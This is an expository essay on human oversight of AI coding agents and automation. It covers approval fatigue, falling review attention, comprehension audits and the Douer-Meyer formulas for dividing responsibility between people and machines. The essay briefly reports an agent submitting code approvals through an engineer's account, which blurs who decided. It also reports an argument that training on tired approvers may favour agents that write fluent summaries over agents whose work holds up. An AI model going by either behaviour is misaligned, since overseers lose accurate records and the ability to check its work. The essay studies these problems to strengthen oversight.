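Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

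Anthropic was arguing for replacing most permission requests with that classifier, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, with none of their own code at risk. Even so, these factors can't easily explain such a wide gap. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) describe required approval as a gate in a process and argue that a gate people pass routinely provides no oversight.

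People are more critical when they have something substantial to judge. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Employers cannot assume that someone who reads code carefully also reads permission requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 64 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, and that their overall code-review habits did not predict this. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to do so for four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

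Programmers who approve fewer of an agent's actions may still supervise it just as closely. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it act without approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may have replaced routine approval with watching for trouble, which could well be an improvement.

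But interruptions and objections are not a reliable measure either. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, whether they wrote much of the code themselves or left it all to the agent. Yet code left entirely to the agent had 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when person and agent worked together. The projects may have differed in other ways, but similar rates of objection did not bring similar security. Counting objections doesn't show whether users checked for security problems, since they may object only to things like the colour of a button.

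### Review records and comments

Review time and comments seem closer to what an employer wants to know, since they concern the code itself. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes a project owner who opened a pull request with an agent's 19-line fix and merged it four minutes later, without review or comment. The owner may have read all 19 lines before opening the request, or none of them. The fix was supposed to make the software faster, so measuring the software's speed would have been better evidence of a proper check than waiting an hour to merge.

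Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined reviews in open-source projects run by AI developers and other large organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the share of pull requests that humans reviewed stayed at about 80 per cent where the researchers detected no AI use. But reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell by more than half. On pull requests with detectable AI use, the rate fell to 36 per cent of its 2024 level.

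The obvious explanation is that reviewers are paying less attention, but over the same period the amount of code submitted by a typical regular contributor rose by 183 per cent, to 2.83 times its earlier level. If reviewers had written exactly as many comments as before, comments per line would have fallen to about this level:

1 / 2.83 = 35 per cent

The calculation is rough because it compares a typical contributor with a total across projects. It suggests that reviewers may be working as hard as ever but giving each line about a third of the attention they once did. If so, the shortage of attention comes from the volume of code that an organisation accepts, and blaming individual reviewers would not reduce it.

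The record also may not show a person's decision at all. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, studied his own company, a London start-up preparing for an outside audit of its controls. The company required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main code. Over two weeks in October 2026, all 263 merges covered by the rule had such an approval, but for 71 of them the only such approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on his decision and sometimes he had left the decision to the agent, but neither he nor GitHub recorded which.

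An auditor who read those records would have seen 71 approvals by the technical lead. The locomotive alerter had the same problem, since an automatic horn may have reset it. Manji recommends keeping separate records of who had the authority to decide and whose account submitted the approval. He also reports that the company's two other engineers said review mattered when it tested a change against something outside the diff. This fits the experiment, in which participants who exposed a defect had usually tested the code against a particular requirement.

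### Whether overseeing erodes the skills it needs

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that these problems will get worse with time. Supervising an agent takes skill in the underlying work and an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing. People build and keep that skill by solving problems themselves, which they do less once an agent solves most of them. Their judgement therefore weakens as the agent improves, and the failures left for them to catch are rare and difficult. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983.

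Mitchell and her co-authors add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever has a fluent summary, training may favour agents that produce fluent summaries over agents whose work stands up to scrutiny.

The evidence that using AI weakens programming skills is strongest for people who are still learning. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. There is less evidence that experienced programmers lose existing skills, and more of it is self-reported. One of Dissanayake's interviewees, for example, felt that their coding was "getting rusty". In the experiment, programmers with more experience of agents did not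 miss more defects. This is weak evidence against a rapid decline, although the people who used agents most may have been better programmers to begin with.

The argument also doesn't separate handing over the work, which removes practice, from examining the agent's code closely, which is itself practice in reading code. Mitchell and her co-authors say in summary that oversight degrades the overseer, yet most of their evidence concerns people who hand over work and check little of it. A programmer who checked everything might keep much of the skill but give up most of the time the agent was supposed to save.

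Motivation may decline as well as skill. Faas, Dargasz and their co-authors followed eight university tutors who reviewed students' conversations with an AI learning assistant for three months. The tutors disliked the repetitive work and remained unsure whether their feedback had any effect.

### Monitoring the quality of oversight

Mitchell and her co-authors propose that organisations measure oversight over time and look for signs of decline:

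- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the work is more complex.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less and less.
- The reviewer does not ask for more information when the stakes rise.
- The reviewer misses errors that somebody has planted in the agent's output.

A fall in disagreement with the agent is ambiguous, since the agent may have improved. Changes in review time are more promising if an organisation compares each person with their own past, as the thoroughness ratings in the experiment suggest. Planted errors, which airports already use to test screeners, are the only item on the list that measures effective oversight directly, but a software company would have to make sure it removed every one before release.

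Mitchell and her co-authors warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers may reuse the data to judge performance. They also warn that people may learn to satisfy a measure once it becomes a target, for example by leaving a diff open for longer. They suggest that someone who misses a planted error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. They also recommend that people regularly do the work without AI, which addresses the loss of skill more directly than any measurement.

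### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test directly whether people understand the work they answer for. They designed their comprehension audits for companies developing the most advanced AI, where agents now write much of the code, and nobody has yet tried them. An audit would work as follows:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge choose a piece of work, at random or because something suggests that nobody reviewed it properly. They study the code and its history.
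2. They give the people responsible short notice of a meeting, so that there is little time to cram.
3. At the meeting, which might last 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure.
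5. After a failure, the company pauses the release of anything that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands it.

Each important aspect must have at least one person on the team who can answer for it, but nobody has to understand everything. The team does not have to explain AI model behavior that no one in the field can explain.

An audit would be hard to pass by habit, like the random interviews suggested earlier for drone overseers. Bodkin and colleagues also expect people to check more carefully if they know they might be audited. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and others, but it again concerns people who perceived themselves as accountable, so it is unclear whether announcing audits would have the same effect.

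An audit tests how well a team understands its code, so it may miss a particular bug. A team could explain its billing system well and still have overlooked how it handles one kind of refund. But a failed audit would help distinguish someone who understood the code and misjudged it from someone who approved it without understanding it, which an approval record cannot do.

Bodkin and colleagues don't want audits to affect anyone's performance review, partly to avoid creating moral crumple zones. They also want companies to keep minutes or recordings that nobody can alter. A court might ask for these records after an accident, and a programmer who foresees this may be less candid about what they don't understand.

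### What audits cost and find

The number of audits a company needs depends on how common failures are. If a share f of its work would fail, the chance that n random audits include at least one failure is:

chance = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25 per cent, 17 random audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 10 per cent, 22 audits give a 90 per cent chance. Audits on this scale would alert a company to a widespread problem but miss most of the failures. If nobody properly understood 100 of a company's 1,000 pieces of work, 22 random audits would find about two of them.

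Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time over three months, or roughly 45 auditor hours and seven staff hours per audit. A large AI company could easily spare this time. At Manji's start-up, which has three engineers, 1,000 hours would be about two thirds of the team's working time over the same period. A firm of that size might manage two or three audits a year, which would be enough to give its engineers a reason to understand their work but too few to estimate how often they fail to understand it.

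### Checking selectively

Checking everything closely would cancel much of the benefit of using an agent. As in the calculation for the drone overseer, it is reasonable to check reliable work less often when little is at stake. Dissanayake's interviewees already adjusted their checking to the stakes. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer lets several agents work without asking permission but returns to manual review for work that affects other teams. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

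Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes a month and its programmers have 80 hours to review them. Spread evenly, that allows 4.8 minutes per change, less than participants in the experiment spent on tasks in which they missed the defect. If the company instead picked 60 changes that could injure somebody and another 20 at random from the rest, it could spend an hour on each. The random reviews would also test whether it was safe to leave the other changes unreviewed. If one in ten of the changes outside the first 60 had a serious defect, the 20 random reviews would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one, although the reviewer would still have to notice it.

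Participants in the experiment were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it, so programmers should not rely on confidence to decide what to check. A rule based on what the code controls, whether a mistake can be reversed and how much the tests cover would be safer. Such a rule also changes who is accountable. In this example, nobody reads 920 of the 1,000 changes, and if one of them causes an accident, the company has to defend its decision to leave it unread. A programmer whose name is on the approval but who was never given time to read the change is much less accountable.

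## A formula for the human share of responsibility

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a formula for causal responsibility, the share of an outcome that comes from the person alone. The paper distinguishes this from role responsibility, the duties for which a person is accountable to others, and points out that a person can keep all of these duties while losing most of their influence on the outcome. A programmer who approves a change without time to read it has almost no influence on what the code will do. An attentive supervisor may also have little influence if the machine is usually right and the supervisor usually agrees with it.

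### Entropy and the formula

The formula uses entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. If a drone overseer never orders a landing, nobody has to guess what they will do next, and the entropy of their action is 0 bits. If their decisions are as unpredictable as a coin toss, it is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two actions. An overseer who lands the drone in one case out of ten comes in between, at 0.47 bits. If one of the two actions has probability p, the entropy is:

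entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

An observer who knows what the machine measured, concluded and recommended can usually predict the final action better than one who does not. Douer and Meyer attribute whatever uncertainty remains to the person:

human share = entropy of the final action, given the machine's variables / entropy of the final action

The share is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine the action, and 1 if they do not help to predict it at all.

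Suppose the drone's computer says "danger" in half of all cases. The overseer's decision matches its advice 95 per cent of the time, and the disagreements are split evenly between the two kinds of advice. Without the advice, an observer could only guess whether the overseer will land the drone, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. With the advice, the remaining uncertainty is:

−0.05 × log₂(0.05) − 0.95 × log₂(0.95) = 0.29 bits

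The overseer's share is therefore 0.29. If they agreed with the computer 99 per cent of the time, it would be 0.08.

A fully attentive overseer has a small share of responsibility when the computer's recommendations are very good, because their attention rarely changes anything. If they study every instrument and then agree with the computer, the drone does what it would have done without them.

The same rate of agreement can give different shares, depending on how often the computer warns of danger. Suppose it warns in only 1 per cent of cases, and the overseer lands the drone after 90 per cent of warnings and 0.1 per cent of "safe" messages. The overseer agrees with the computer 99.8 per cent of the time, yet their share is 0.20. If the computer warned in half of all cases, the same rate of agreement would give a share of only 0.02. When landings are rare, there is little uncertainty about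 what the overseer will do, so a few independent decisions make up more of it.

### How ability affects the share

Douer and Meyer calculated the share for a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and gives a human operator the final say. They assumed that the operator has some independent information, knows how good the machine is, and combines that information rationally with the machine's classification. They described how well the operator and the machine each distinguish targets from non-targets by sensitivity (d'), the measure used for baggage screeners.

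The operator's share of responsibility fell below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as sensitive. When the two were equally sensitive, the share was 40 to 60 per cent if both were good and 60 to 80 per cent if both were poor, because a poor aid gives the operator little reason to change their mind.

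The operator's share also rises if the machine's designers weigh the possible errors differently from the operator. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is normally less than 10 per cent. But it can reach 40 to 50 per cent if the machine's threshold of evidence for attacking is far higher or lower than the operator's, because the operator then has good reason to overrule advice based on different priorities.

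In this model, it makes no difference whether the weapon waits for approval or attacks unless the operator stops it. The operator has the same information in both cases and so makes the same decision. However, the model ignores time, which matters a great deal to people like the Patriot operators, who had ten seconds to veto an attack.

### Calculated, measured and perceived shares

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested these predictions on 60 students who acted as factory inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle whose height was an imperfect sign of whether an item was defective, together with a red or green signal from an aid. For half of the students, the researchers made the heights of good and defective items easier to tell apart. Everyone used both an accurate aid and a less accurate one. The researchers calculated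 the students' actual shares from their last 50 decisions with each aid:

| Students | Aid | Calculated share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% |
| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% |

The error in the second row is large because the less accurate students trusted themselves too much. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the accurate aid. A larger human share of responsibility can therefore mean worse decisions.

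In a second experiment, 30 less accurate students used two equally sensitive aids. One almost never missed a defect but wrongly flagged 65 per cent of good items. With this aid, the calculated human share was 73 per cent and the measured share was 85 per cent. With the other, the calculated share was 12 per cent and the measured share was 43 per cent. An aid that gives many false alarms leaves more of the decision to the person.

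The calculated and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98 across the six conditions in the two experiments. This is good evidence that the model predicts when people will have more or less influence. It is weaker evidence that the calculated shares are accurate, since in two conditions the calculated share was more than 30 percentage points below the measured share.

The students also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale, and their ratings broadly followed their measured shares. In the first experiment, the less accurate students rated their contribution 4.3 on average with the less accurate aid and 2.5 with the accurate one. Their opinion of the aid explained these ratings better than their actual contribution did. The questions asked whether they had relied on the aid and whether they could have done as well without it, so the answers are about influence, not about having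 to explain their decisions.

The students also rated how much they agreed that a human "remains responsible" when using the aid. Douer and Meyer treat this rating as a judgement of another person's responsibility. Agreement was again lower for the accurate aid, but it averaged at least 4 out of 7 in every group. The students seem to have thought that a person with little influence could still be responsible.

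After an accident, people may make even less allowance for a person's reduced control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

Douer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the formula to a common fault in a dairy factory. The automation was so much better than the operator that the best policy was always to follow it, which made the operator's share of responsibility zero. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes this work as a proof of concept, limited to simple automation and one kind of failure.

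### The sense of agency

The sense of agency is psychologists' term for the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. One way to measure it without asking people about control is to have them estimate the time between an action and its effect. People perceive this interval as shorter when the action is voluntary than when a similar movement is involuntary, which is called intentional binding. A longer estimate therefore suggests a weaker sense of agency.

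Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure with 13 people with no particular expertise in flying. In a simulator, another aircraft appeared on their path, and avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to carry it out. Depending on the condition, the computer did none of these, the first, the first two, or all three. Between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds later, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated the delay, and after every nine trials they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

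Participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings with each step the computer took over. Although they pressed the same button at the end in three of the four conditions, they felt less like the cause when the computer had chosen the heading, and less still when it had also entered it.

The two measures had an average within-participant correlation of −0.84, but each participant's correlation came from only four conditions. The measures were also not fully comparable, since under full automation participants pressed nothing and had to judge the delay from a light and a sound. It is also uncertain what binding measures. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* suggests that controlling when something happens may be enough to produce binding.

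The participants' feelings were mostly accurate, because they did contribute less as automation increased. But a sense of agency can be mistaken. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, people felt more in control of an automated object when it responded to their actions in a way unrelated to the task. A designer could use such a response to make supervisors feel more responsible without giving them more control. Berberian and colleagues left open whether people with a stronger sense of agency also perform better.

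### Influence and care

The formula counts everything the machine's variables cannot predict as the person's contribution, including slips and guesses. Suppose the drone's computer again says "danger" in half of all cases and is wrong in 5 per cent, with false warnings and missed dangers equally common. Four overseers would then score as follows:

| Overseer | Human share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
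| Always follows the computer | 0 | 95% |
| Overrules it in a random 5% of cases | 0.29 | 90.5% |
| Overrules it only when it is wrong | 0.29 | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |

The formula measures how much influence overseers have, not how careful they are. The second and third overseers have the same share, although one makes things worse and the other corrects every error. The overseer with the coin has the largest share, while one who always did the opposite of what the computer advised would score 0.

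Douer and Meyer avoid this problem in their theoretical calculations by assuming that the person acts rationally. In their experiments, where the students did not always act rationally, they also measured how accurately the students told good items from defective ones. An employer would need to do the same, because a change in an overseer's share of responsibility has no clear meaning without a record of how often the overseer was right.

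*Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021) separates influence from blame. It bases responsibility for the future on how much a person's choices can change the probability of a bad outcome, and responsibility for the past on the risks they took instead of avoiding that outcome. Suppose a drone flight has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash if the overseer watches and a 5 in 10,000 chance if they stream a television show. The overseer can change the probability by 4 in 10,000, and streaming the show adds that much unnecessary risk. This model fits a duty to watch better than an entropy share does, because the overseer takes the same risk whether or not the drone crashes.

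Ordinary judgements of blame also seem to depend on conduct. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 participants in which people blamed agents for breaking norms, whether the agent was a human or a machine.

### From an average to a single accident

The formula gives an average over many events, but blame usually concerns one. An overseer who corrects the computer's only error in 1,000 decisions may have a share of about 0.01, even though the outcome of that decision depended entirely on them. In 2019, Douer and Meyer acknowledged that their measures do not evaluate a person's responsibility for a specific past event.

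The formula also assumes that neither the person's behavior nor the machine's changes over time, which is unrealistic for someone in the third hour of a watch. Saad and Meyer, in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, have since proposed a model for decisions during which conditions change.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer two measures for single events. The first starts with what a rational person would believe after combining the machine's information with their own. The closer this is to what they would have believed from the machine's information alone, the smaller their share. The second measures how reasonable the person's action was, given what they knew:

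reasonableness = e^(expected value of the chosen action) / e^(expected value of the best action)

The best action scores 1. Suppose the overseer has reason to think there is a 10 per cent chance of danger. An unnecessary landing costs 1 unit, and flying on into danger costs 20. The expected cost is 0.9 for landing and 2 for flying on, so flying on scores:

e^(−2) / e^(−0.9) = 0.33

If an investigator expressed the same costs in units a tenth of the size, the score would fall to about 0.00002, so they would have to justify their choice of units as well as the costs.

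This measure has a more serious limitation in cases of inattention. The score depends on the information a person had, and an overseer who was looking out of the window may have had no reason to order a landing. Continuing the flight could then score 1. To identify the fault, the investigator would have to assess the earlier decision to look away.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) instead focuses on whether a person could have prevented the outcome. In its example, a lorry ran into a car braking at a yellow light. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the collision by braking.

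An earlier model by Chockler and Halpern, which Douer and Meyer discuss, turns a similar idea into a number:

responsibility = 1 / (N + 1)

Here N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's action made the difference. If an attentive operator would have avoided the Tempe crash, as the NTSB thought likely, N is 0 for Rafaela Vasquez and her responsibility is 1. But Uber's engineers could also have prevented the crash by writing better software, so their responsibility is 1 too. These scores identify who could have prevented an accident but do not divide the blame the way the jury did in the Benavides case.

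### Blaming inattentive operators

Douer and Meyer warn that people who contributed very little to a bad outcome may face legal liability and blame themselves for it, a risk close to Elish's moral crumple zone. They describe an operator in an isolated room who authorises a weapon to fire by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The operator has no other information, so lacks the epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require. Paying closer attention to the light would not help the operator recognise a wrong target, so inattention would be a poor explanation for a wrongful attack.

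However, a low measured share does not by itself excuse an overseer. An overseer who stops watching and accepts everything the computer recommends reduces their own share to zero. If a court used that figure to decide blame, the most negligent overseers would appear the least responsible.

It would be fairer to compare the measured share with the share that a competent, attentive person would have in the same job. If the model gives 47 per cent for such a person and the measured share is 5 per cent, the overseer is probably ignoring useful information. If the model gives 2 per cent and the measured share is zero, attention could rarely have made a difference, and the employer should explain why the job exists in that form. An investigator still has to examine the accident itself, because the supervisor of a very reliable car may have a tiny share on average but still have a clear view and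 a working brake pedal when the car fails, as Vasquez did.
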